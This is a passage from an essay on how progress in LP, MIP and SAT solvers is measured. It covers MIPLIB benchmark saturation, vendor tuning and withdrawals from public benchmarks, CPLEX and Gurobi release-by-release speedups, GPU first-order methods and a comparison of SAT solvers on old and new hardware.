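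Koch, Martin and Pfetsch tabulated these moves for two editions of the library. MIPLIB 2003 began with 22 easy instances, 3 hard and 35 unsolved. A year later 21 were unsolved, and by 2012 there were 44 easy, 12 hard and 4 unsolved. MIPLIB 2010 had 134 unsolved instances in May 2011 and 103 fifteen months later. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, Mittelmann (2019) reported that 70 were still unsolved.

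Faster machines seldom move an instance from unsolved to solved, because few unsolved instances need only a little more computing time. On MIPLIB 2010, Koch, Martin and Pfetsch found that solvers finished some instances within minutes and others not at all, with few in between. To measure the effect of hardware alone, they ran the 1998 version of SIP on a machine about 30 times faster than the original. The geometric mean time fell from 40.2 seconds to 1.2, but SIP solved only five more of the 59 instances than the 41 it had solved in 1998.

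Speed on solved problems and the number of solvable problems are both reasonable measures of progress, but a 30-fold gain in speed increased the number of solvable problems by about an eighth. The choice of measure is therefore important to anyone extrapolating. Koch and colleagues describe the same effect with a curve of instances sorted by solve time. Faster computing flattens the part of the curve that was already low, while better algorithms push its steep end to the right, so more instances can be solved.

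MIPLIB also reclassifies instances in batches. Its changelog records 30 instances becoming easy in one update in 2024, and the maintainers moved another 30 from hard to easy in January 2026. These dates reflect when somebody rechecked the list, and solvers may have become able to solve the instances within an hour at any time since the previous check. The decline in open instances looks smoother. MIPLIB's file of open instances from its 2017 edition, which has one name per line, shrank from 6.4 kilobytes in November 2018 to 4.3 in January 2026, which suggests that about a third of them have been solved.

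Five instances from MIPLIB 2003 were still unsolved, despite substantial effort, when Koch and colleagues wrote. One of them, dano3mip, is a telecommunications problem from a 1995 paper, with 13,873 variables, of which 552 are yes-or-no decisions. In 1998, SIP spent an hour on it without finding any plan that satisfied the constraints. According to MIPLIB's *instance details dano3mip* page, the best known plan's objective value (lower is better) fell from 691.9 in 2018 to 664.0 in 2022, but the instance is still open because nobody has proved that a better plan doesn't exist. Another of the five, t1717, has a similar history, with its best known value falling by about 9% in the years after 2018. These improvements help users who only need a good plan, but they don't change the count of open instances.

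### Saturation and replacement

MIPLIB's first edition appeared in 1992, and its curators have replaced the collection roughly every seven years since 1996, with new editions in 2003, 2010 and 2017. They replace it because once solvers can solve almost every instance, the collection no longer separates better solvers from worse ones. The 2010 edition had 361 instances, including a benchmark set of 87. Six years later, the curators regarded the benchmark set as solved.

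Its successor, the 240-instance benchmark set of MIPLIB 2017, is nearing the same point. In November 2025 results shown on the website *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, the commercial solver COPT solved 91% of the instances, and a virtual best solver combining all the programs in the table solved 93%. Another edition, MIPLIB 2024, was still unpublished in March 2026.

Saturation is less of a problem for solver tests than for tests that record only success or failure, as many tests of AI agents do. When two solvers both finish an instance, their times still show which is faster, unless the times are too short to measure. Koch and colleagues had to drop 19 MIPs from their comparison for this reason. A harder test set makes the differences measurable again, but its results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. A trend across several editions of MIPLIB therefore has to be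 chained, with the difficulties that brings.

### Selection and tuning

People rarely submit a model to a public collection because a solver solved it quickly on the first attempt, so Koch and colleagues expect collections to lean towards difficult instances. The curators of MIPLIB 2017 then limited the benchmark set to instances that at least one solver could solve at the time. This set suits comparisons of current solvers, but it favours the new software in a comparison over twenty years. It excludes problems that were still too hard near the end of the period, but can include any number that were too hard at the beginning.

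A collection fixed before the progress took place avoids this bias. The fall in MIPLIB 2003 from 35 unsolved instances to 4 is therefore stronger evidence than a large speedup on instances chosen afterwards. However, developers can study a public collection for years and tune their solvers to it, and Koch, Martin and Pfetsch warn that the falling counts probably overstate progress for that reason. Koch and colleagues report considerable tuning on the 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB in particular.

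Even a careful average over a well-chosen collection may be a poor guide to a given user's problems. The three leading commercial solvers showed thousandfold differences on individual MIPLIB 2010 instances. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch conclude that the average is useless to someone with one particular class of problems, and that anyone could assemble a test set on which a chosen solver wins by that factor. All three vendors were advertising their product as the fastest. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, add that public benchmarks cover only a small fraction of real optimization problems.

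Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University who has run public solver benchmarks since the late 1990s, has tried to detect tuning directly. His LP benchmark has 49 published instances and 16 that he keeps secret. *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2025) reports one version of the test, in which a solver called XOPT was 4.15 times slower than COPT on the published instances and 6.63 times slower on all 65. XOPT must have done much worse on the 16 secret instances to shift the overall average that far. The ratio for the open-source solver HiGHS barely changed, from 17.0 to 17.1.

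Tuning would produce that pattern, but the pattern isn't proof of it. The long-established solver MOSEK also got worse, from 5.95 to 7.49, while SoPlex improved from 116 to 94.1. There are only 16 secret instances, so the most likely explanation for some of these shifts is that those instances happen to suit some methods better than others.

For MIPs, Mittelmann shuffles the constraints and variables of the MIPLIB 2017 instances. This leaves the mathematics unchanged but removes the advantage of a program tuned to the published order. In October 2025, OptVerse, a Huawei solver that Mittelmann calls "the AI code", led this benchmark with an average of 117 seconds, against 133 for COPT. Because the shuffle was old, he drew a new one and reran the test. In the results he published in March 2026, COPT averaged 101 seconds and OptVerse 173. SCIP and HiGHS had also become faster, and OptVerse was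 the only program in both tables that had slowed down.

Some of that reversal may be due to software updates made at the same time as the shuffle, and some to chance. When Tobias Achterberg recompiled a 1990s version of CPLEX for Koch, Martin and Pfetsch, any change in the compiler's settings changed the number of branches the solver examined. Running on several cores adds to the instability. In the shuffling experiment by Koch and colleagues, the new solvers' variability score rose from 0.07 on one thread to 0.11 on eight. Averaging over hundreds of instances removes most of this noise, but a lead as small as OptVerse's 14% in October is worth checking with a second run.

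### Vendors withdraw from the public benchmarks

Mittelmann's tables were for years the main independent record of solver performance. Vendors used the tables in their advertising but also objected to them. In 2007 he published a comparison of CPLEX with Xpress, and Xpress's owner asked him to leave Xpress out in future. FICO later bought Xpress and in 2010 asked him to include it again.

At the 2018 annual meeting of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, Gurobi claimed that Mittelmann's benchmark showed its solver was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress on 99 instances from MIPLIB 2017. Mittelmann had used all 240, and he maintains that only the full set is a benchmark. Gurobi apologized on the last day of the meeting. IBM and FICO, which owned CPLEX and Xpress, still demanded that he remove their solvers' results, and he decided to remove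 Gurobi's as well.

Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* records that Gurobi later returned to the tables but left again in August 2024, and that Alibaba's MindOpt followed that December. Gurobi explained that many of the test sets were too small by current standards, and that the administrators lacked the time and resources to validate solutions and detect over-tuning, especially now that developers can tune solvers with machine learning. Mittelmann shares the worry about tuning, and his evidence from the secret instances and the new shuffle suggests it is reasonable.

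These departures distort the public record of progress. In results from 2023, Gurobi solved 227 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 instances within two hours, and COPT solved 212. By late 2025, COPT was the best solver left in the table, with 218. A plot of the best published result would show a decline from 227 to 218, even though COPT had improved and nothing suggests that Gurobi got worse. The tests ran on different computers, but the main reason for the decline is that Gurobi was no longer in the table.

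Many commercial solver licences contain a "DeWitt clause", which forbids users to publish benchmark comparisons without the vendor's approval. In *Expanding the Focus* (2026), GAMS, which sells optimization modelling software, introduced a workaround that Mittelmann now hosts on his site. The company runs COPT, CPLEX and Xpress on 233 instances from MIPLIB 2017, with a ten-minute limit per instance, and publishes only the best, mean and worst of their three scores. Readers can see how far commercial solvers are ahead of open-source ones, but they can't track any one commercial solver from year to year.

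In the October 2026 edition, at least one commercial solver proved optimality on 212 of the 233 instances, and all of the commercial solvers did so on 144. HiGHS, the strongest open-source program by this count, proved optimality on 128.

GAMS, however, mainly scores solvers on the primal integral rather than on proof. The primal integral is the average, over the ten minutes, of a penalty based on the quality of the best plan found so far. The penalty is 2 while the solver has no plan, at most 1 once it has one of reasonable quality, and 0 when the plan is optimal, so lower scores are better. A solver that finds nothing for one minute and then has a plan with a penalty of 0.1 for the other nine scores (1 × 2 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.29.

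The open-source programs rank differently by this measure. Nvidia's cuOpt, which runs on graphics processors, had an average of 0.0088, about five times better than HiGHS's 0.0447 and better than the commercial mean of 0.0122. But cuOpt proved optimality on 86 instances, far fewer than HiGHS. A dispatcher who needs a workable timetable within minutes would therefore prefer cuOpt, while an engineer who needs a guaranteed minimum would prefer HiGHS, and they would draw different conclusions about how quickly open-source solvers are catching up.

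GAMS's successive editions are hard to compare over time because the test conditions have kept changing. In October, the company moved all the solvers to a single type of machine and gave most of them ten threads each. In its November update, GAMS (2026) dropped the fixed number of threads. One comparison from earlier in the year held the hardware constant, and in it a new release of cuOpt cut the average from 0.0887 to 0.0426. GAMS ran each solver only once on each instance and relies on the size of the test set to even out random variation.

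### What a speedup buys in problem size

A faster solver lets users solve larger problems in the same time, but how much larger depends on how quickly the work grows with problem size. If each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the work, a 1,000-fold speedup lets users add only about ten variables, whether they start with 50 or 500.

More generally, if each added variable multiplies the work by b, a speedup of S lets a solver handle log(S) / log(b) more variables in the same time. The table shows how much a speedup of 1,000 increases the largest problem a user can solve, starting from size 100.

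| How the work grows | Largest size before | Largest size after |
|---|---|---|
| doubles with each variable | 100 | 110 |
| rises by 10% with each variable | 100 | 172 |
| with the cube of the size | 100 | 1,000 |
| in proportion to the size | 100 | 100,000 |

When solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables, a speedup that is the same at every size adds only a fixed number of variables to the largest problem that can be solved, while reducing the growth rate helps much more. If a new method cut the growth from doubling to 10% per variable, the amount of computation that used to solve a 100-variable problem would solve one with 727 variables. The measured speedup would depend heavily on the benchmark's instances, from about 400 times at ten variables to about 60 million times at 30. With a time limit, the old method would fail on anything much larger, and the reported speedup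 would depend on the limit.

Real MIPs do not have a single growth rate, and three versions of the network problem dano3mip give some idea of the range. The full version has 13,873 variables, of which 552 are yes-or-no decisions, and 3,202 constraints. It has been open for three decades, throughout the speedups that Bixby, Lodi, and Koch and colleagues measured. MIPLIB also contains two easy versions with the same number of variables and constraints, but only 69 and 115 yes-or-no decisions.

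Sometimes an algorithm removes exponential growth from a whole class of problems, and no speedup figure describes that well. LP is the classic case. As Huang and colleagues recount, Klee and Minty showed in 1972 that the simplex method can take exponentially long on some LPs. Khachiyan's 1979 method solves every LP in polynomial time, so its speedup over the simplex method on instances like Klee and Minty's grows without limit as the instances get larger.

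Khachiyan's method was slow and numerically unstable in practice, and Bixby reports that people quickly stopped using it for computation. Huang and colleagues know of no widely used solver that includes it. Practical polynomial-time methods came only with Karmarkar's work in 1984. Meanwhile, the simplex method still had an exponential worst case but became about 43,500 times faster on the production-planning model behind the PCAST example. Measured speed and guaranteed growth rates can thus improve almost independently, and a chart of solve times would not have shown the theoretical breakthrough of 1979.

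For MIPs, developers remove exponential growth from narrower classes of problems. A small case is the presolve step that settles Bixby's two-variable example. Without that step, even a machine a million times faster would search forever. The step also removes the difficulty from every other problem that contains the same pattern.

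## Jumps and stalls in the release histories

Developers add techniques like that presolve step to a solver one release at a time, and some releases gain far more speed than others. In Bixby's test of twelve CPLEX versions on MIPs, most of the eleven upgrades brought a moderate speedup, and version 6.0 arguably brought none. But version 3.0, from 1994, was nearly 5.5 times faster than its predecessor, and version 6.5, from 1998, was more than 10 times faster.

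Because speedups multiply, counting doublings is a fair way to compare one step with the total. The 29,000-fold gain is 14.8 doublings. Version 3.0 contributed about 2.5 and version 6.5 about 3.3, so two of the eleven steps account for 39% of the total. The other nine steps together gave a speedup of a little over 500-fold, an average of 2.0-fold each. If versions 3.0 and 6.5 had also been twofold releases, the total gain would have been about 2,100-fold, with a doubling time of 17 months instead of 13. The line on a logarithmic chart would have been less steep but just as straight.

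### CPLEX 3.0 and the dual simplex method

Bixby attributes the 1994 jump to the dual simplex method reaching maturity. The method dated from 1954, but solvers of the 1970s used it almost only inside branch-and-bound.

People in the industry called one airline's fleet-assignment model, with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables, unsolvable. In 1987 CPLEX 1.0 ran on it for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding any plan that satisfied the constraints. Bixby then changed the code to handle degeneracy, a condition in which so many constraints meet at one corner that the simplex method can take many steps without improving the cost. After that, CPLEX could solve the model, but slowly. John Gregory of Cray solved it in 1,200 seconds with a barrier code called OB1 and recommended giving up on simplex.

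Bixby tried the dual simplex method instead, and then changed the rule by which it picks its next edge. Dantzig's original rule compares edges by the gain per unit of the variable that changes. The steepest-edge rule compares them by the gain per unit of distance travelled. Bixby later timed CPLEX 3.0 on the same model, on one workstation:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex | 27,765 |
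| Dual simplex, Dantzig's rule | 2,440 |
| Barrier | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex, steepest-edge rule | 273 |

Moving from primal to dual made the solver 11 times faster, and the new edge rule made it another nine times faster. These figures come from one notoriously difficult model, so the 5.5-fold average speedup on MIPs is a better guide to what most users gained. MIPs benefited because branch-and-bound solves many nearly identical LPs.

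### CPLEX 6.5 and thirty years of unused theory

The larger jump in 1998 came from ideas published years earlier, some of them decades earlier. Vendors had rewritten their MIP codes in the early 1970s and then did not change the basic methods until the late 1990s. The codes got faster during that time, which Bixby attributes to faster machines and better LP algorithms. Meanwhile, researchers steadily published theory about integer programs.

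In 1983 Crowder, Johnson and Padberg modified IBM's commercial solver MPSX/370, and in 1987 Van Roy and Wolsey modified SCICONIC, a British one. Using cutting planes and presolve, both teams solved collections of real MIPs that had looked intractable for ordinary branch-and-bound, but the vendors did not adopt these techniques.

According to Bixby, the 1970s codes held back better ones because they were good enough to dominate the market. They were also closed systems. Grötschel and Holland, who were adding cuts to travelling-salesman problems, complained that MPSX/370 was poorly suited to generating constraints during a solve. CPLEX was easier to build on because its LP solver came as a library that other programs could call.

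For version 6.5, the CPLEX developers tried to include as many of the unused ideas as they could. According to Bixby, this new generation of solvers had many families of cuts, numerous small presolve steps, better rules for choosing where to branch, and a dozen heuristics, which are quick methods for finding good plans. Users could now run a solver on a difficult real MIP with default settings and have a reasonable chance of getting an answer. Bixby believes the leading researchers would have called this impossible beforehand.

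A small example explains why tighter constraints mattered so much. Suppose a company can open a depot for 1,000, and the depot could serve up to ten customers. Let y be 1 if the depot opens and 0 if it doesn't, and let x1 to x10 be the share of each customer's demand that it serves. The shortest way to write that a closed depot serves nobody is

x1 + x2 + … + x10 ≤ 10y.

If only one customer needs the depot, the LP can set y = 0.1 and count only 100 of the depot's 1,000 cost. Replacing the single constraint with ten (x1 ≤ y, x2 ≤ y, and so on) leaves the company with the same whole-number plans, but the LP must now set y = 1 to serve a customer in full, so it includes the depot's true cost.

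Branch-and-bound can discard a branch once the LP shows that it contains nothing better than the best plan found so far. If the LP underestimates costs tenfold, the search can discard almost nothing until it has fixed most of the yes-or-no decisions, and 30 possible depots have about a billion combinations. A constraint added at the start of the search applies in every branch, so a modest tightening can remove most of the work. Presolve can make this replacement before the search begins. A cutting-plane routine gets the same result by adding only the constraints, out of the ten, that the current fractional plan violates.

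### Switching components off

Developers estimate what each component contributes by switching it off and measuring how much slower the solver becomes. For CPLEX 6.5, they did this with 78 models that earlier versions could not solve but version 6.5 solved in under 1,000 seconds.

| Component | Slowdown without it |
|---|---|
| Cutting planes | 33.3 |
| Presolve | 7.7 |
| Improved choice of branching variable | 2.7 |
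| Presolve repeated within branches | 1.3 |
| Heuristics | 1.1 |

Version 6.5 had just made all 78 models solvable, so the factors are probably much larger than a typical user would have seen. The ranking is more reliable. In a later test of the same kind, Bixby and Edward Rothberg found that turning off presolve made CPLEX about ten times slower, and that only turning off cutting planes slowed it more.

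Bixby and Rothberg also disabled the families of cuts one at a time. Huang and colleagues recount that the solver's performance fell most without the oldest family, Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, which had been available for almost forty years. These cuts extend the rounding trick that produced 2x + 3y ≤ 15 in the workshop example to problems in which some variables may be fractions. Ralph Gomory published them in 1960, but most people who wrote solvers considered them useless in practice until Egon Balas and his colleagues revived them in the 1990s.

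Achterberg and Wunderling repeated the exercise for CPLEX 12.5 and tried to remove a bias from it. Picking models on which one version was slow puts that version at a disadvantage, because some of its slow runs were bad luck. They instead grouped models by the longest time that any of the compared versions needed, which treats all versions alike. They found that many kinds of cut helped on a wide range of models, while some helped only on particular types.

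### Releases since 2009

Gurobi's releases brought steadier gains than CPLEX's. Bixby published a list of them in 2015 and Bixby another in 2017:

| Step | 2015 list | 2017 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2.0 to 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4.0 to 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5.0 to 6.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 6.0 to 6.5 | 1.4 | |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | | 2.5 |
| Total | 38.6 | 43.2 |

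The two lists give different gains for the same releases. Bixby put the total gain from version 1.0 to 5.0 at 16.2 in 2012, 12.8 in 2015 and 9.3 in 2017. The difference must come from the models or the test conditions. One possible reason is that developers tune each release on the models they have at the time, so its gain looks smaller on models that arrive later.

No step in the table is nearly as large as CPLEX 6.5, and none shows the gains ending. But the releases came further apart. Gurobi took about three years, from 2009 to 2012, to reach version 5.0, and on the 2017 figures its speed doubled every 11 months in that period. The next two versions together made it about 4.6 times faster but took more than four years, so the doubling time rose to about two years.

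CPLEX appears to have slowed down in the same way after 1998. Its doubling time was under nine months up to and including the 1998 jump and 22 months afterwards, assuming that the 30-fold speedup from version 6.5 to version 11 that Hvattum, Løkketangen and Glover cite belongs to Bixby's chained series, as seems likely.

The direct comparisons that Koch and colleagues summarize also suggest a slowdown. CPLEX's doubling time roughly tripled between the five years to 2002 and the following ten years, and on the hardest models it rose from 7 months to 19. The two studies used different test sets and time limits, so the exact ratio means little. Still, both the chained and the direct figures suggest that CPLEX improved faster while its developers were implementing the old theory.

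New companies have caught up with the leaders quickly. Gurobi started in 2008, and its first release matched CPLEX 11 a year later, although its founders Bixby and Rothberg had inside knowledge of CPLEX. In China, Cardinal Operations launched COPT in 2019, Alibaba launched MindOpt in 2020 and Huawei launched OptVerse in 2021. According to Huang and colleagues, each took first place on Mittelmann's LP benchmark when it first appeared. COPT added MIPs only in 2021, and four years later it led the public MIP table, from which Gurobi had withdrawn. Much of what makes a solver fast must therefore be in the open literature or known to people who change employers. A young solver's steep improvement from release to release can also be mostly catching up, in which case it is a poor guide to how fast the best software is advancing.

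### Linear programming stops, starts and stops again

Some evidence supported the mid-1980s belief that LP software was mature. Its basic methods had hardly changed since the early 1970s, and the newer PC programs did not seem to have found anything better. In 1986 Sharda and Somarajan used 16 problems to compare LP programs for the new IBM PC with MPSX/370, an older program, on a mainframe. The best PC program, LINDO, solved 14 of them and was on average 166 times slower than MPSX/370. Bixby estimates that the mainframe was about 15 times faster than the PC, so MPSX/370 would have been about 11 times faster than LINDO on equal hardware.

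Yet the best commercial codes could be slow or fail on LPs of quite moderate size. Grötschel and Holland had LPs with about 1,500 constraints and 2,500 variables that MPSX either took almost three hours to solve or could not solve. Bixby recalls seeking funding for research on LP computation in 1987 and 1988 and getting none.

By then Karmarkar had published his 1984 paper, and the work it prompted transformed the field. AT&T built a commercial system, KORBX, around his method, but the system largely failed as a product. Other researchers noticed that the method was closely related to the logarithmic penalties Fiacco and McCormick had studied in the 1960s, and combined the two lines of work into the barrier methods that solvers use today. OB1, the code that Gregory ran on the airline model, became generally available in about 1991. Simplex developers faced strong competition for the first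 time and, to Bixby's surprise, kept pace.

The two methods also worked well together. In 1989 American Airlines released a crew-scheduling LP with 837 constraints and 12,753,313 variables. Bixby and four colleagues solved it on a Cray in 247 seconds by starting with a small subset of the variables and adding promising ones in rounds. They used a barrier method for the first five rounds, crossed over to a corner, and finished with simplex. Bixby says this project produced the first really fast crossover.

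Some of that decade's jumps had several causes. In the early to mid-1990s the computer maker SGI worked with CPLEX on a barrier solver that ran about 40 times faster than IBM's rival product, OSL. When American Airlines considered merging with US Air and needed to evaluate the combined fleet quickly, OSL took three to four hours and the new solver took five minutes. Newer hardware contributed a factor of three to four to the speedup, running on eight processors contributed a factor of four to five, and a better ordering of the calculations contributed another three to four. Only the better ordering was strictly an algorithmic gain, but a customer would have seen a single 40-fold jump.

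Then progress nearly stopped. Bixby reported "essentially no improvements" in the standard LP algorithms between 2004 and 2012, and he was still reporting little progress in 2017. He later dated a recovery to about 2015, saying that simplex methods became roughly three times faster on large models over the next seven years. That is a doubling about every 4.4 years, compared with every 16 months before 2004.

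Hardware probably explains part of the stall. Chip makers were adding cores instead of making each core much faster, and extra cores hardly help simplex methods. Barrier methods benefit more, but the crossover that usually follows them is a simplex calculation and has to proceed step by step. If crossover takes a fifth of the solve time on one core, extra cores can't make the whole solve more than five times faster.

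Demand may explain another part. Most practitioners regarded LP as a solved problem because solvers routinely handled models with millions of variables. According to Bixby, LPs held up only about 2% of real MIPs, but the delays could be severe. On one scheduling model, the first LP took 18 hours, and the solver needed 92 days and 1,710 branches to find its first workable plan, which was within 3.7% of the best possible cost.

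### First-order methods on graphics processors

The latest change in LP began with graphics processors (GPUs), which chip makers had developed for other uses. A GPU has thousands of simple cores that carry out the same operation on different data, and the AI industry has paid for much of its recent development. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, explain why the classical LP methods gain little from GPUs. Simplex must take its steps one after another, and a barrier method must solve a large system of equations at every step.

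Researchers timed the main operations inside LP solvers on a GPU and on an ordinary processor, using data from 383 MIPLIB instances. The GPU's speedup for multiplying the constraint matrix by a vector grew in proportion to the size of the problem. Cholesky factorization, the most computationally demanding part of most barrier methods, sped up much less, and its speedup varied unpredictably between instances. A related factorization sped up little or not at all on average.

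First-order methods need only the multiplication. The best known is PDLP, whose GPU version is called cuPDLP. It keeps a trial plan and a trial price for each resource, and corrects them in turn. For the problem of minimizing c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0, with prices y, one round of the underlying method is

x_new = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy))
y_new = y + σ(b − A(2x_new − x)),

where τ and σ are step sizes. In the workshop example, the method would make more of a product that earned more than its resources cost at current prices, and would raise the price of labour if the plan used more than 6 hours. The prices settle at 1.25 for an hour and 0.75 for a kilogram. At those prices, each product costs exactly what it earns: 5 for the first and 8 for the second. PDLP adds several refinements, such as restarting the process at well-chosen moments.

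Accuracy is the main limit, because the plan only gradually approaches the optimum. Huang and colleagues put the typical tolerance of GPU solvers at around one part in 10,000. For the workshop, that would be an error of a few grams in 45 kilograms, which hardly matters. The same tolerance matters more for badly conditioned problems, in which small errors in the plan can become large errors in the cost.

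Within that limit, the results are strong. Huang and colleagues report that cuPDLP-C, a rewrite in C, was 50% faster than the original and reached the top of Mittelmann's LP ranking. It has a clear advantage over simplex and barrier codes on extremely large LPs. In semidefinite programming, a related field where the unknown is a matrix, the GPU solver cuLoRADS solved problems with matrices of ten million rows and columns in 10 to 60 seconds. Earlier solvers on ordinary processors needed at least dozens of hours for each.

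MIPs have benefited less so far. Branch-and-bound restarts the dual simplex method from an exact corner, so an approximate LP answer has to go through crossover first. In 2023 Gurobi argued that GPUs were a poor fit for solvers because they handle sparse data badly (most entries in a table of constraints are zero) and because every branch needs a different calculation. PDLP has largely overcome the problem with sparse data, at least for large LPs, but the problem with branches remains. GAMS's tests are consistent with this, since Nvidia's cuOpt found good plans quickly but proved relatively few of them optimal.

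A test that runs old and new software on the same ordinary processor would miss most of this progress, because the method helps only on hardware that did not exist in 2004. The progress therefore can't be attributed to algorithms or hardware alone.

### Theorems and solver speed

Khachiyan's ellipsoid method surprised the public more than Karmarkar's method did, but it helped solvers less because it converges so slowly. It surrounds all the possible answers with an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an oval, and tests the point at its centre. If that point violates a constraint, the method cuts the ellipsoid in half, discards the half that cannot contain an answer, and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the other half. With 1,000 variables, each step shrinks the volume by only about 0.05%, so halving it takes about 1,400 steps. Khachiyan proved that the number of steps is polynomial,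 but it's far too large for practical models.

Karmarkar's projective method improved on Khachiyan's bound and ran efficiently on computers, but solver developers soon replaced it with barrier variants. His paper helped solvers as much by attracting talented people to a field that had seemed finished as it did through the method itself.

The ellipsoid method had practical effects in other fields. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (Grötschel and Nešetřil, 2023) describes how mathematicians used it to prove that many other optimization problems have polynomial-time methods. A technical difficulty in analyzing the method also led Lovász to a procedure for simplifying grids of points, now called the LLL algorithm. People do run LLL on computers, and cryptographers used it to break a family of encryption schemes.

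On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). The practical value of these two new theorems is also in question.

One is a strongly polynomial algorithm for LP, in which the number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. Khachiyan's and Karmarkar's methods need more steps if the numbers in the problem have more digits. Grötschel and Nešetřil describe an earlier result that removed the dependence on the digits of the costs but not of the constraints.

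The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Gil Kalai also discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (November 2026). The conjecture held that any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron are joined by a path of edges whose length is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. The disproof, which passed the proof checker Lean, shows that some polyhedra have corners with no such path between them. Simplex methods travel along edges, so on those polyhedra even a perfect rule for choosing edges would need too many steps from a badly placed start. The new LP algorithm therefore can't simply be the simplex method with a better rule for choosing edges.

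Nobody appears to have published a practical speedup from either result, less than two weeks after their release. The disproof concerns the worst polyhedra and makes no existing solver slower. The algorithm could turn out to be useful, but it solves a problem that doesn't hold solvers back today. Commercial codes mostly calculate with numbers of about 16 digits, so the steps that extra digits would add are rarely what makes a model slow. A polynomial number of steps can also be enormous, as it was for Khachiyan's algorithm. Seven years passed between Karmarkar's paper and the general release of OB1, so the lack of a speedup after two weeks is weak evidence about whether one will come.

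AI is also used, less spectacularly, to tune solvers. Alibaba's MindOpt, for instance, includes a tuner that can improve the performance of MIP solvers. A tuner looks for better settings for a solver's existing methods, so it is unlikely to produce a jump like CPLEX 6.5's, which came from adding methods. Tuning gains can also be fragile, as OptVerse's lost lead on Mittelmann's reshuffled problems suggests.

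### A steady line or a shrinking stock of ideas

The release histories support two explanations of why solver progress looked exponential for so long. The hopeful one is that many people worked on many components, each success multiplied the speed by some factor, and the jumps averaged out over a decade or two. The trend would then continue as long as enough people keep working on solvers, and a forecaster wouldn't need to know where the next jump will come from. Gurobi's releases fit this explanation best, with a series of speedup factors between 1.3 and 2.5 and no single breakthrough.

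The other explanation is that solver developers were using up a stock of ideas that had accumulated while nobody implemented them. The dates fit this well:

| Idea | Origin | When it became important in commercial or general use |
|---|---|---|
| Dual simplex method | 1954 | 1994, in CPLEX 3.0 |
| Gomory's mixed-integer cuts | 1960 | 1998, in CPLEX 6.5 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 1960s | about 1991, in OB1 |
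| Ellipsoid method | 1970s | never |

A backlog of thirty or forty years can be used up only once. Progress on MIPs did slow after 1998 when measured by date instead of version number, and LP progress almost stopped after 2004. The starting date of the CPLEX series also flatters the trend. It begins in 1991, near the end of two decades in which commercial MIP methods had hardly changed. If a series had started in 1974 and measured no gain at all before 1991, the same 29,000-fold speedup would give a doubling time of 27 months instead of 13. (That overstates the difference, because better LP codes did speed up MIPs in those years.)

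The jumps were also less independent than the hopeful reading requires, and progress that depends on earlier progress tends to come in bursts. Each time a solver adds a cut, it has to solve the LP again with one more constraint, so the cuts of 1998 would have helped much less without the dual simplex method of 1994.

However, the stock of unused ideas is not fixed. Karmarkar's paper added to it and led researchers to revisit work from the 1960s. GPUs made first-order methods competitive for LPs that had been too large for ordinary processors. Neither development came from vendors improving last year's release, and counting the unused ideas in 1985 would not have helped anyone predict either one.

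MIP solvers improved more steadily, probably because they have more parts that can improve. When LP algorithms stalled in 2004, developers could still work on cuts, presolve, branching rules and heuristics, and MIP solvers kept getting faster. LP solvers have only a few methods, and when simplex and barrier both stopped improving, LP solvers stopped getting faster for about a decade.

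## Competitions for logic solvers and automated planners

Satisfiability (SAT) solving and automated planning help show whether jumps and stalls also occur outside LP and MIP. SAT solvers decide whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Automated planners look for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Both fields hold regular public competitions, so their records come from many research groups instead of a few companies.

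### How SAT solvers learn from dead ends

A SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which holds if at least one of its conditions is met. For example, "a or not b" holds if a is true or b is false. The solver must find values that satisfy every clause or prove that none exist. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "a or not b" becomes the linear constraint a + (1 − b) ≥ 1, so SAT is a MIP with only yes-or-no variables and nothing to minimize.

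In the early 1990s most complete solvers used DPLL, named after its inventors Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, guesses again, and goes back to its last guess when it reaches a contradiction. In conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which took over in the late 1990s, the solver also works out which guesses caused each contradiction and records a new clause that forbids that combination.

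Suppose a problem contains the clauses "not a, or not d, or e" and "not a, or not d, or not e". The solver guesses that a is true, then guesses twenty unrelated variables, then guesses that d is true. The first clause now requires e to be true and the second requires it to be false. A DPLL solver sets d to false and continues. Each time it later changes one of the twenty unrelated guesses, it may set d to true again and fail in the same way, up to 2^20 (about a million) times. A CDCL solver combines the two clauses into "not a, or not d" and never tries the pair again. Like a cutting plane, the new clause speeds up the search without removing any solution.

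In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) give some idea of the size of this jump. They tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without special hardware tricks. On a 2019 machine, his DPLL solver finished 4 of 200 instances within 900 seconds, and his CDCL solver finished 98. When a preprocessor simplified each problem first, the counts were 45 and 104. Preprocessing could therefore compensate for much of what DPLL lacked, just as one MIP component can partly compensate for another.

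### New solvers on an old machine

Bixby had asked his audience to choose between new software on an old machine and old software on a new one. Fichte and colleagues ran that comparison for SAT. Their old machine was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and their new one was a Xeon server from 2019. Each run was limited to 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory. The table shows how many of the 200 instances each solver finished.

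| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
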